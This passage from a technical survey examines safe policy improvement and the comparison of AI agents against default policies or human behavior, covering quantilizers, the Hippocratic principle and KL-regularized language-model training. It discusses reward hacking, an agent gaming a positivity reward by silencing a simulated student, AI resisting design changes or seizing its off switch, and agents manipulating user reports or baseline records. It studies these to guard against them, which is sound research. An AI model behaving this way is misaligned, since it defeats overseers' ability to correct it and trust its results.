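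Laroche and colleagues object that a deployed policy may take every action some of the time, in which case the assumption removes all the uncertainty and the method treats the model as correct. They add that the method's safety test always failed in their experiments.

### Copying the deployed policy where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues' own method, *baseline bootstrapping*, is simpler. It counts how often each action appears in the record for each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the deployed policy. The method gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.

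Suppose the record has 100 days with muddy water, and N is 20:

| Dose | Days in the record | Deployed policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| High | 15 | 0.15 | 0.15 (copied) |
| Very high | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 (copied) |

Low and medium doses have enough data, and medium has the better estimate, so it gets the whole 0.80.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

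**V(p) ≥ V(d) − ζ**

where, in Simão and colleagues' restatement,

**ζ = [4 · Vmax / (1 − γ)] · √[(2 / N) · ln(2 · |X| · |A| · 2^|X| / δ)] − [V̂(p) − V̂(d)]**

The symbols have these meanings:

- ζ is the loss that the guarantee allows, so the margin m is −ζ.
- δ is the largest chance that the guarantee fails.
- Vmax is the largest value, positive or negative, that a policy can have.
- γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. The closer it is to 1, the further ahead the policy has to plan.
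- N is the threshold count.
- |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.
- V̂ is a policy's value in the model estimated from the data.

The first part of ζ allows for errors in the model, and the second subtracts the improvement the model predicts. When the predicted improvement is larger than the possible error, ζ is negative and the new policy is truly better.

In practice the first part is very large. One of Laroche and colleagues' tests uses a grid of 25 squares with four actions and γ = 0.95, where no policy can be worth more than 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first part is about 128, so the theorem doesn't rule anything out. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of every action the policy is free to change. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes the reverse calculation, in which the user fixes ζ and δ and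 a search finds the N they require. At thresholds low enough to be practical, the evidence that the method is safe has to come from experiments.

On the grid, the deployed policy had a value of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues ran 100,000 trials, each time generating a dataset, training a new policy on it and measuring that policy's performance. Plain optimization in the estimated model beat the deployed policy on average, but in the worst 1% of runs it did much worse, sometimes even with very large datasets. The deployed policy took some actions so rarely that a large dataset contained only one or two examples of them, and a single lucky outcome could make a terrible action look excellent. Baseline bootstrapping did at least as well as the deployed policy even in the worst 1% of runs, except with low thresholds and the smallest datasets.

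The benefit of bootstrapping depends on how good the deployed policy is. On randomly generated problems with a poor deployed policy, plain optimization was safe and gave better results than bootstrapping when data were scarce. With a very good deployed policy, only the bootstrapping methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. In a simulated helicopter task with a neural network, plain training produced policies that were worse than the deployed one on average. Bootstrapping improved on the deployed policy on average, and with thresholds of 8 or more it also did so in the worst 10% of runs.

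A fixed threshold of 20 observations treats an action observed 19 times very differently from one observed 20 times. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead give each state an error budget. Any change in an action's probability uses up budget in proportion to the uncertainty about that action, so the policy can make small changes even where there is little data. The theoretical bound is weaker, but in their experiments the method was safer and performed better on average.

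Copying also requires the deployed policy's probabilities, which may be unavailable when staff made the decisions. Simão and colleagues estimate them from how often each action appears in the record. Estimating them adds a term to ζ that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded runs, but they found little loss of performance.

### Capping how much more likely an action can become

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the *likelihood ratio*, which is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. Their method has six steps:

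1. Run a policy known to be safe, and record the reward and the loss from each action. The loss could be 1 if the action breaks a constraint and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Train a new policy on part of the record and keep the rest for calibration.
3. Choose a risk limit α, the highest acceptable average loss.
4. For a given cap β, give each action the smaller of two numbers: its probability under the new policy, or β times its probability under the old one. Then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
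5. Start with a very small β, which reproduces the old policy, and raise it gradually. At each value, reweight the calibration records to estimate the capped policy's average loss, and include one imaginary record with the worst possible loss. Keep the last β before the estimate goes above α.
6. Use the capped policy, by drawing actions from the old or the new policy and discarding some so that the rest occur with the right probabilities.

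With β = 2, the fourth step works like this:

| Dose | Old policy | New policy | Smaller of new and 2 × old | Capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The new policy would have made a high dose twelve times as likely, and the capped policy makes it four times as likely. The final ratio is higher than β because of the rescaling.

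Picking the most ambitious policy that seems safe normally favors policies whose risk the data happen to understate. Calibrating the choice of β itself is meant to remove this bias. Prinster and colleagues prove that

**average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε**

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β would change, in proportion, if one calibration record were different. With α = 0.10, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.118. The proof requires the old policy's own average loss to be at most α, and the situations the agent meets to keep coming from the same distribution. It also uses exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

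Unlike the acceptance rule, this guarantee uses an absolute limit, α. If the deployed policy breaks a constraint 2% of the time and α is 5%, the new policy may break it more than twice as often. Setting α to 2% would require the new policy to break the constraint no more often than the deployed one, but the imaginary worst-case record can then push the estimate above α even for the deployed policy, in which case the method changes nothing. The method also doesn't guarantee that the reward will improve.

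The three main experiments were as follows:

- **Medical answers.** A language model answered medical questions, and a filter removed claims that the model was less sure of. Prinster and colleagues tested 20 limits on the share of false claims, from 0.5% to 10%, over 25 random splits of the data. Their method kept the average share at or below each limit, and retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives. This experiment tested a related way of setting a threshold, without a likelihood cap.
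- **Choosing training data.** A program started with 48 examples from one of three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, and picked ten more. Some examples broke an artificial constraint. With α = 0.2, the method kept violations at the target while prediction errors fell, in some cases further than without the cap.
- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the test. The cap kept violations under control, and with α above 0.6 the results were slightly better than with no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

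An α of 0.6 allows 60% of proposals to fail. That may be acceptable when a failure wastes one laboratory test, but results at that setting are little help in judging how much improvement is possible under the failure limits a water plant would need.

### Better on average, worse for some

Suppose the plant serves two districts:

| District | Incidents, deployed controller | Incidents, candidate |
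|---|---|---|
| Old town | 4 | 7 |
| New town | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |

The candidate passes the test when judged on the total, even though the old town has 75% more incidents. None of the three guarantees above would prevent this. The first two cover the value from the start of the process, and Prinster and colleagues' guarantee is an average over situations, which they say is less informative about any particular decision.

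Nadjahi and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a policy counts as an improvement only if V(p) ≥ V(d) from every state. They prove an approximate version, in which the loss from every state is at most ε · Vmax / (1 − γ), where ε is now the error budget. For this bound to hold, the new policy must stay within the budget, and its choices in every state must be at least as good on average, in the estimated model, as the deployed policy's. Nadjahi and colleagues call this a strong constraint that leads to conservative solutions. Their algorithms satisfy it only if they stop after a single round of improvement.

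Even this guarantee protects the old town only if the state includes the district. If the state includes only the muddiness and flow of the water, the value from each state is still an average over both districts.

The problem also appears when training language models. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a model on mathematics problems and divided the test questions into five groups by difficulty. Between steps 250 and 500 of one training run, the average of the five groups' accuracies rose by about 0.1 percentage points, but accuracy fell in three groups. The drops were 0.5 points or less and could be noise, but a test on the average alone would have missed them even if they were real.

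The engineers could test each district separately, but this would need more data. With ten equal districts, each has about a tenth of the incidents, and the random error is about three times as large relative to the count. A candidate that helps everywhere may fail the test in several districts by chance.

### What the deployed policy permits and forbids

Using the deployed policy as the default permits a replacement to repeat every harm that policy already does. A candidate with 12 incidents a year passes at a margin of zero, even if 12 is far too many. Baseline bootstrapping can even require the harm to continue. Suppose a bug makes the controller skip dosing on 1% of muddy days. The record contains too few of these skipped doses to reach the threshold, so the new policy must also skip dosing on 1% of muddy days. Laroche and colleagues have a variant that allows the new policy to lower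 the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so the engineers could remove the bug. This variant has no proven guarantee, though it was usually the safer version in their experiments.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that safe policy improvement assumes the deployed policy is safe. They add a *shield*, which uses the data and a list of unsafe states to exclude actions likely to lead to those states. In their experiments, the shield improved average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. But someone has to decide which states are unsafe, and the comparison with the deployed policy was supposed to avoid such judgments about harm.

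The same default also rules out changes too different from anything in the record. If the controller has never used a certain chemical, reweighting has no days to count, bootstrapping copies a probability of zero, and capping allows only a multiple of zero, which is still zero. These methods would not use the chemical even if it would prevent every incident.

More varied data would help. When Laroche and colleagues collected the grid data with a policy that chose actions at random, plain optimization became safe with 100 recorded runs. Random dosing would be unacceptable for drinking water, but the engineers could try the chemical in a test basin or on a few supervised days. They would have to justify the trial on other grounds, such as laboratory results, because the deployed policy's record contains no evidence about the chemical.

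### Frozen and rolling defaults

After the first replacement, the organization has to decide what to compare the next candidate with. A *frozen default* stays the same, while a *rolling default* changes each time the organization accepts a new policy. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* uses a rolling default, since every candidate has to beat the current driving policy.

A rolling default with a tolerance for loss can drift a long way. Suppose the plant accepts any candidate with at most 0.5 more incidents a year than the current policy. The first update can raise the count from 12 to 12.5 and the second to 13. Each update looks harmless, but by the tenth the count can reach 17. With a default frozen at 12, the limit is 12.5 for every update.

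A margin of zero removes this planned drift but not the statistical errors. If ten successive candidates are very slightly worse than the policies they would replace, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the engineers would have to test each candidate at the 0.5% level, which means adding 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.645. Candidate B, with an estimate of 10 and a standard error of 1.0, would then have an upper bound of 12.6 and fail.

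A frozen default becomes outdated as policies improve and conditions change. If later policies bring the count down to 6, a limit of 12.5 allows the next update to double it. If a new reservoir supplies cleaner water, the original controller might now have only 7 incidents a year, so comparing candidates with the recorded 12 makes them look better than they are. The engineers could freeze the controller itself and estimate how it would perform today, but that estimate gets harder to make the longer the controller has been out of use. A rolling default stays current because the organization is always collecting data on it, although an agent that influences those data could deliberately worsen the record it has to beat.

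An organization can use both defaults at once. The plant could require each candidate's count to be at most 0.5 above the current policy's and no higher than 12.5. This would prevent the drift to 17, though the count could still rise from 6 back to 12.5 in thirteen steps. To protect the gains, the engineers could compare candidates with the best policy so far, or set a total tolerance of 0.5 across all updates.

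Some methods limit the size of each step instead. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) study agents that keep collecting data as they learn. They show in theory that performance improves steadily if each new policy stays close enough to the current one. Their algorithm matched or exceeded standard methods on a set of 57 Atari games. When the data never change, however, Nadjahi and colleagues note that staying close to the deployed policy is too conservative, while staying close to the latest policy eventually gives the same result as no limit.

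### Resetting the reference model in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same choice. After a model has learned from text, they often train it further with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good answers. To keep the model from changing too much, they compare it with a *reference model*. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual reference as a frozen copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning began, which means the reference has learned largely from human writing. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that the reference can also be the previous version of the policy.

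The training objective is

**average reward − λ × KL(p, reference)**

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the trained model and the reference, taken over the trained model's answers. This is a distance penalty, so no test checks whether the new model is at least as good.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs the penalty can eventually dominate, so the model almost stops improving. A *reference reset* fixes this by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, so the default is updated during training instead of staying fixed.

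Ackermann and colleagues work out what resets do to the penalty. If training finds the best policy for the objective, the probability of each answer is proportional to

**reference probability × exp(reward / λ)**

After a reset, this result becomes the new reference, and another round multiplies it by exp(reward / λ) again. After i rounds the factor is exp(i × reward / λ), the same as for a single round from the original reference with a penalty of λ / i. Suppose λ = 1 and two answers start out equally likely, but one earns 1 point more. The higher-reward answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other after one round, and about 22,000 times as likely after ten. As with the drift from 12 to 17, limiting the change in each round doesn't limit the total change.

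The resets nevertheless improved results in most of Ackermann and colleagues' tests on summarizing Reddit posts. The table shows how often a separate judging model chose the trained model's summary over a reference summary.

| Model | Frozen reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
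| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Weakening the penalty alone didn't produce the same gains. Ackermann and colleagues think resets work better because long training between them leads the model to answers that the reward measures more accurately. The advantage of a rolling reference depends on the task, though. On a second task, following general instructions, resets were slightly better than a frozen reference for one model size and worse for two.

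Removing the reference can be much worse. In another experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on school mathematics problems while another language model graded its answers. It got 37.5% correct at the start. Training with no penalty for moving away from a reference reduced this to 1.9%, while training with a frozen reference raised it to 55.5%. The best result, 67.8%, came from a method that uses no reference and instead steers training away from answers whose reward changes sharply with small changes to the model. Staying near a default is therefore not the only protection against a faulty reward.

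Ackermann and colleagues' results on five groups of mathematics questions also show how much the choice between a frozen and a rolling default can matter. In the run without a penalty, accuracy was higher at step 1,000 than at the start in all five groups, so the model would pass against a frozen default even if each group were tested separately. It would fail that test against a rolling default last updated at step 250, because accuracy had since fallen in four of the five groups. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose from 11.7% at the start to 15.2% at step 250, then fell to 14.3% at step 1,000.

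## Using a person's own behavior: how far an agent may depart from it

The default can also be what a particular person, usually the agent's user, would do. The water plant's engineers might ask whether a candidate doses better than the operator on duty would have that day. Once the agent has acted, nobody can observe what the operator would have done, so the agent has to predict it, sometimes in situations she has never faced. Researchers have proposed several limits on how far an agent may depart from such a prediction, and most let the agent hand a decision back to the person.

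### The Hippocratic principle

In March 2021 Kosoy proposed the *Hippocratic principle*, which says that an AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's beliefs, than if it had left them to the user. In her setting, the user and the AI share a single channel, such as a keyboard. At each step the AI either presses a key or leaves the step to the user. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), Steven Byrnes points out that the user and the AI therefore have the same possible actions, which would not be true of a person and a robot cooking together.

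In the notation used so far, the principle is

**for every T: average over worlds w of [V_w(d, T) − V_w(p, T)]₊ ≤ ε**

- w is a possible world, which includes how the environment works, how the user behaves and what she values.
- The average weights each world by the probability that the AI gives it at the start.
- d is the default, in which the user does everything herself, and p is the AI's policy.
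- T is the event at which someone measures the outcome, such as the end of a project. It has to be certain to happen under any policy.
- V_w(p, T) is the expected value, in world w, of the state at T, as the user judges it.
- [x]₊ equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so it keeps shortfalls and drops gains.
- ε is a small tolerance.

The informal version refers to the user's beliefs, but the formula uses the AI's probabilities and includes the user's judgment through V. The two versions agree only to the extent that the AI's starting probabilities reflect what the user believes.

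Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the user alone would reach 50 in both. The AI would reach 60 in the first and 46 in the second. Its average is 53, so it passes the ordinary acceptance rule with the margin set to zero. Under Kosoy's formula, the gain of 10 in the first world doesn't offset the loss of 4 in the second. The shortfalls are 0 and 4, which average 2, so the AI fails unless ε is at least 2.

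The AI still averages over chance outcomes within each world. It may take a gamble that could go badly if the gamble is worth taking in every world it considers likely, but not if the gamble is worth taking only when the AI is right about which of those worlds is real.

The formula averages over possible worlds, so it is more lenient than the robust baseline regret of Petrik and colleagues, which uses the worst model in the set. A shortfall of 100 in a world with a probability of one in a thousand adds only 0.1 to the average. So ε has to be small compared with the worst loss, or the principle permits a small chance of disaster.

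An AI that hands every step over to the person always satisfies the principle, because its policy is then the default and the shortfall is therefore zero in every world.

Kosoy wants the principle because it helps a user decide whether to run a Hippocratic AI or keep thinking about better designs. Thinking further is one of the things she could do alone, so running the AI is at least as good by her own judgment, to within ε.

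Kosoy also expects such an AI not to resist changes to its design. Even if resisting would help in most worlds, the harm to the user in a few would still count in full, so the AI could resist only if it was confident that resisting is harmless. Byrnes is suspicious of how easily this follows, since he finds it very hard to prove the same thing about any realistic learning algorithm. Kosoy replies by comparing her argument to a security proof in cryptography, which covers every possible attack without listing them, provided its assumptions hold.

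Those assumptions are hard to meet here. The AI needs reliable information about the user's behavior and preferences. The guarantee also covers only what the AI sends through the shared channel, so it doesn't cover an AI that exploits a bug to reach the internet. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

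### Quantilizing from the user's behavior

Handing over every step doesn't help the user, so Kosoy also had to show that an AI could satisfy the principle and still be useful. Her example uses a *quantilizer*, an agent that samples from the top fraction of a reference distribution of actions instead of taking the single best one. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in 2015. With the user's behavior as the reference, it works like this:

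1. Predict how likely the user is to take each possible course of action.
2. Rank the courses of action by an estimate of how good they are.
3. Going down from the top, keep courses of action until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction f.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the user's own probabilities.

In an invented example from the water plant, f is one fifth and the estimate comes from the gauges, so falsifying a gauge reading gets the highest score.

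| Course of action | Operator | Estimated score | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify the gauge reading | 0.01 | 99 | 0.05 |
| Take a fresh sample, then dose | 0.09 | 90 | 0.45 |
| Check the gauge, then dose | 0.30 | 70 | 0.50 |
| Dose without checking | 0.60 | 50 | 0 |

The first two rows account for 0.10 of the 0.20, so only a third of the third row's probability is included. Dividing by 0.20 makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that maximized the score would falsify the reading every time.

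No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/f, because the quantilizer either drops an action or divides the part that it keeps by f. The same holds for any group of actions. If the user would cause corruption with probability e, then

**the agent's probability of causing corruption ≤ e / f**

With e = 1% and f = 1/5, the limit is 5%. The bad action in the table reaches this limit because it ranks at the top. If it ranked at the bottom, the quantilizer would never choose it.

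The designer doesn't need to know which actions are bad. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes an unknown cost function whose average is small under the reference distribution, which can describe the choices people make. For any such function, the quantilizer's average cost is at most 1/f times the reference's. This bound protects against a faulty measure of value, which the acceptance rule alone does not do.

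At f = 1 the agent copies the user, and as f approaches zero it picks the action with the highest score among those she might take. The bound becomes useless well before f reaches zero. If e = 1%, the bound allows corruption half the time at f = 2% and always at f = 1%. Kosoy says that f should be much more than twice e.

A quantilizer doesn't automatically satisfy the Hippocratic principle, because it may raise the hourly risk of disaster from the user's 1% to 5%. It must also do enough good in the other hours to make up for the added risk. Suppose an ordinary hour of the user's work counts as 0 points and a disaster as −100. The user then averages −1 point an hour, and disasters may lower the quantilizer's average by 5. In that case, its other 95% of hours must average about 4.2 points to match hers. If a disaster counts as −10,000, they must average about 421.

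### Timeline-driven learning

Kosoy's proposal needs an estimate of how good each course of action is, which it gets from the user. Suppose the user is working on a hard problem and reports at the end whether she has solved it. Suppose also that she has a 1% chance of solving it and a 2% chance of wrongly reporting success because someone has misled her or tampered with the reporting channel. Only a third of reported successes would then be real, so an AI that selects for reported success would mostly select false reports.

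Kosoy's solution is to ask about the near future. Most people facing a hard task expect to fail eventually but not soon. So the user keeps reporting a *timeline*, meaning her probabilities of success and failure by various times if she carried on alone. The method, which Kosoy calls *Hippocratic timeline-driven learning*, goes roughly as follows:

1. At first the AI hands over most steps. It learns what the user tends to do and how her reports change after different actions.
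2. It then considers a short maneuver, perhaps an hour long, after which the user would carry on as before.
3. It quantilizes over what the user might do in that hour, ranking each option by the prognosis it expects her to report at the end.
4. It takes over only if it can show that the likely improvement outweighs the added risk. Otherwise it hands the hour to her.
5. After the hour the user reports again, and the AI considers another maneuver.

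Corruption of the user or the channel counts as failure, so her reported chance of failing within the hour also limits the chance that her own behavior corrupts the report in that time. In Byrnes's version of the example, she is 99% sure she won't fail in the next hour, however likely she thinks eventual failure is. The AI draws five samples from its model of her behavior and takes the one with the best predicted report. The chance that at least one of the five leads to failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, so the chance that the AI picks such a sample is no higher than that.

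Byrnes uses Russian roulette to explain why the AI can't imitate anything it has seen the user do. If she played once and survived, an AI that treated her actions as safe might sign her up to play repeatedly. Kosoy's earlier methods avoided this by assuming that the user never makes an irreparable mistake. Timeline-driven learning allows such mistakes but assumes that she knows how likely they are. If her real risk is 3% an hour but she reports 1%, the limit is 15%, so the AI can multiply her overconfidence as well as her errors.

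Repeating the maneuver also compounds the risk. At 1% an hour, a user working alone has an 18% chance of disaster over 20 hours. At 5% an hour, the chance is 64%. The rest of the AI's work has to improve her prospects enough each hour to justify that risk.

In the discussion of Kosoy's proposal, someone worried about repetition for a different reason. An AI with its own long-term goal could choose humanlike actions at every step and still achieve that goal. Kosoy answered that her AI has no such goal during a maneuver, because it ranks options only by the user's evaluation at the end of the hour. This answers the objection but makes the proposal depend heavily on the user's evaluations. An AI that could influence the user's reports could easily make its maneuvers look good.

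### The chess objection

Chess programs beat people partly by making moves that look bad to people. The Hippocratic principle applies at every T, so it seems to require the AI to play through positions that the user recognizes as good. That might rule out much of what makes these programs strong. The user may also approve of a move for the wrong reason, and her approval is then poor evidence that the AI is doing what she would want.

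Kosoy replies that the AI can play far better than the user without leaving positions she can judge. In each short maneuver, it aims for a position that she would rate as good but would need luck to reach alone. Suppose she would reach such a position alone one time in five, and a game has ten maneuvers. If her successes are independent, she would play as well as the AI in about one game in ten million.

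The same calculation shows that limiting each maneuver does little to restrict the game as a whole. A bound of e/f for one maneuver becomes e/f¹⁰ for all ten together, which is too large to be useful for any realistic e. As with the repeated resets of a reference model, small departures can add up to a very large one. The user protects against a bad game by judging the position after each maneuver.

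Kosoy admits that such an AI would still lose to a program that simply tried to win, but she thinks it might be good enough. She also notes that users can trust a move they don't understand, for example if they know it came from an exhaustive search of the possible continuations. In that case the AI has given them information that improves their judgment of the move.

Byrnes doubts that anyone can build the predictor safely. If the user is about to write down a new idea in a blog post, an AI can predict how she will later judge it only if it has already thought of the idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes thinks this takes a system that sets its own goals while learning, and that such a system might, for example, take control of its off switch to keep learning. Kosoy agrees that this kind of learning is necessary and says she is trying to include it in her theory. Byrnes rates his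 confidence in the post as low, but his objection applies to any default that depends on predicting a person well.

### Divergence from a model of a person

Language-model training already uses a default based on human behavior, because the usual reference model predicts human writing. KL divergence, which measures distance from the reference model in this training, also applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer with f = 1/5 has a KL divergence from its reference of at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

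The reverse doesn't hold, because divergence is an average and an agent can use its whole divergence budget on a single act. If an act has a probability of one in a million under the reference, the quantilizer can raise it to at most five in a million. An agent with a divergence budget of 1.6 nats for that decision can raise it to about 15%.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem, which is that the reference is only a model of the person. Training makes KL(person, model) small by penalizing the model when it gives a low probability to something the person did. The limit on the agent makes KL(agent, model) small. The quantity that matters for safety is KL(agent, person), and neither the training nor the limit makes it small.

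Suppose a person would never take a certain action, and a model of her gives it a probability of 1% but otherwise matches her. KL(person, model) is only 0.01, so the model is excellent by the usual measure. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what she never would. An agent that always takes the action diverges from the model by only ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

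One might expect more training data to remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues argue that it hardly helps, for four reasons:

1. In a new situation, a careful predictor can't rule out everything that the person would in fact never do, so it gives such actions some probability.
2. An agent trained to maximize reward can find those actions and make them much more likely.
3. Policies that get nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them.
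4. A careful predictor is especially slow to rule out simple behavior.

The proof uses an idealized predictor that includes every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis about the person, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until some event E that has never happened before, then predicts a policy that gets nearly the maximum reward. No data from before E can distinguish the two, so the longer one loses weight only for its extra length, by a factor of 2 for each additional bit.

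If the twins are 20 bits longer, they keep about a millionth of the weight. An agent can wait for E and then act as the twins predict, at a one-time cost of about 14 nats. A real twin would probably need many more bits. In general, for any target value v below the best attainable, there is a policy p that does better than v and satisfies

**KL(p, model) < c × [K(U) + K(E) + K(v × q) + a small constant]**

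Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the agent's objective, q is the probability that the model gives to the history so far, and c is a fixed factor. Neither the person's habits nor the amount of training data appears in the formula. If a policy must take control away from people to get near-maximal reward, a limit loose enough to allow that policy doesn't protect them, even if the people in the data would never behave that way.

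As data accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Another measure of distance wouldn't necessarily be better. *Total variation distance*, for example, is based on differences between probabilities instead of ratios. Under a limit on this distance, only the actions that are best for the reward become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the person. A KL limit at least rules out any action that is impossible under the reference.

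### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and the student's lines came from Mixtral, an openly available language model trained only to predict text. A second model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the rating was the agent's reward. Each chat ended after 256 tokens (word fragments). Mixtral was also the reference for the agent's behavior.

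Cohen and colleagues couldn't find a weight for the usual KL penalty that worked, because the agent either ignored the penalty or failed to learn. Instead, they set a hard limit on the total KL divergence over a whole chat, at either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

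The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many empty replies fit into 256 tokens. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the transcript made further silence likely under Mixtral, so continuing used very little more. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the spacing change or for reliably keeping the student silent, but the agent still used most of it to move toward silence.

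Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher with less optimization.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model over 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Untrained model over 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points. With the same total budget, empty lines were about as frequent in longer chats for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents. A limit on the average divergence per token can therefore look strict even when the total is large enough to change the agent's behavior permanently.

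An agent with a budget of 10 nats can make an event certain even if its probability under the model is only one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers are silent in this way less often than that, even when a student has just said something that calls for an answer. If so, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict. This is plausible, but it depends on how often people behave like that, which nobody measured.

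The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behavior that the model hasn't ruled out. It doesn't test the third reason in the argument, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning the most reward. A condescending teacher is also much less serious than a loss of control, and Cohen and colleagues say the model and the training were both too weak to show the failure their theorem describes.

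### Asking for help when the model is unsure

Cohen and colleagues sum up the usual method as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". When the reference is a model that predicts the person's behavior, the agent avoids only actions that the model predicts with certainty the person would never take. They propose "Don't do anything I mightn't do" instead, which also rules out actions the person might never take.

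To apply this, the imitator keeps every hypothesis about the person that is still reasonably plausible. It ranks hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps one if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. It then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. Suppose three hypotheses about an operator remain, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

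| Action | First | Second | Third | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dose | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Call the supervisor | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Untried chemical | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |

An ordinary predictor uses the weighted average and gives the untried chemical a 2% probability, which an agent could then amplify. The cautious imitator gives it zero. Its probabilities add up to 80%, so in the remaining 20% of cases it asks the operator what to do.

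As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real person would, so any agent within a certain divergence of the imitator is within the same divergence of the person. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis is kept forever if α is smaller than δ times that hypothesis's starting probability. With δ = 0.01 and a starting probability of one in a million, α must be below one in a hundred million. An α this small keeps many hypotheses, and the more of them disagree, the more often the imitator asks.

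The requests become rarer over time, and the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite. A probability that falls as 1/t^0.4, where t is the number of steps so far, would meet this condition. At the millionth step, the agent would still have about a 0.4% chance of asking, and it would never stop asking altogether. An organization that uses such an agent therefore has to keep someone available who can still do the work.

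Nobody knows how to compute this imitator or a good approximation of it. One could train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the models might all miss the same plausible hypothesis. So only a proof supports their alternative, although their evidence against the usual method includes an experiment.

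The proof is also strongest for actions that the person would *never* take. If she would take an action once in a million decisions, an agent that can use 10 nats on one decision could raise that probability to about 76%, even with a perfect model of her. A designer who worries about rare human acts would need a much smaller budget or, as in quantilization, a cap on how much the agent can raise the probability of each action.

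### What a person's behavior permits and forbids

An agent that makes the user's usual mistakes as often as the user does satisfies the Hippocratic principle. At the water plant, the human operators have 9 contamination incidents a year, so an agent with 9 would pass. If the default is one operator who has 14, an agent with 12 passes on her shifts even though it does worse than the average operator. This is one reason to compare an agent with a group of people rather than with one person.

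Quantilization permits more than this. If the agent quantilizes over plans for a whole year with f = 1/5, the bound allows up to 45 incidents, more than the 40 the plant would have with no dosing. The actual number could be far lower, since the bound is calculated for the case where the agent's ranking favors the worst plans. But the engineers couldn't rely on the bound alone to show that the agent is better than no dosing.

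"The user's rate" can also mean either errors per decision or errors per day. An operator who makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions, and takes 50 decisions a day, makes an error about every 200 days. An agent with the same error rate per decision that takes 50,000 decisions a day makes five errors a day. A limit on each decision treats the two as equal, but Kosoy's formula doesn't, because it compares the state of the world at T, which includes the damage from the agent's extra errors.

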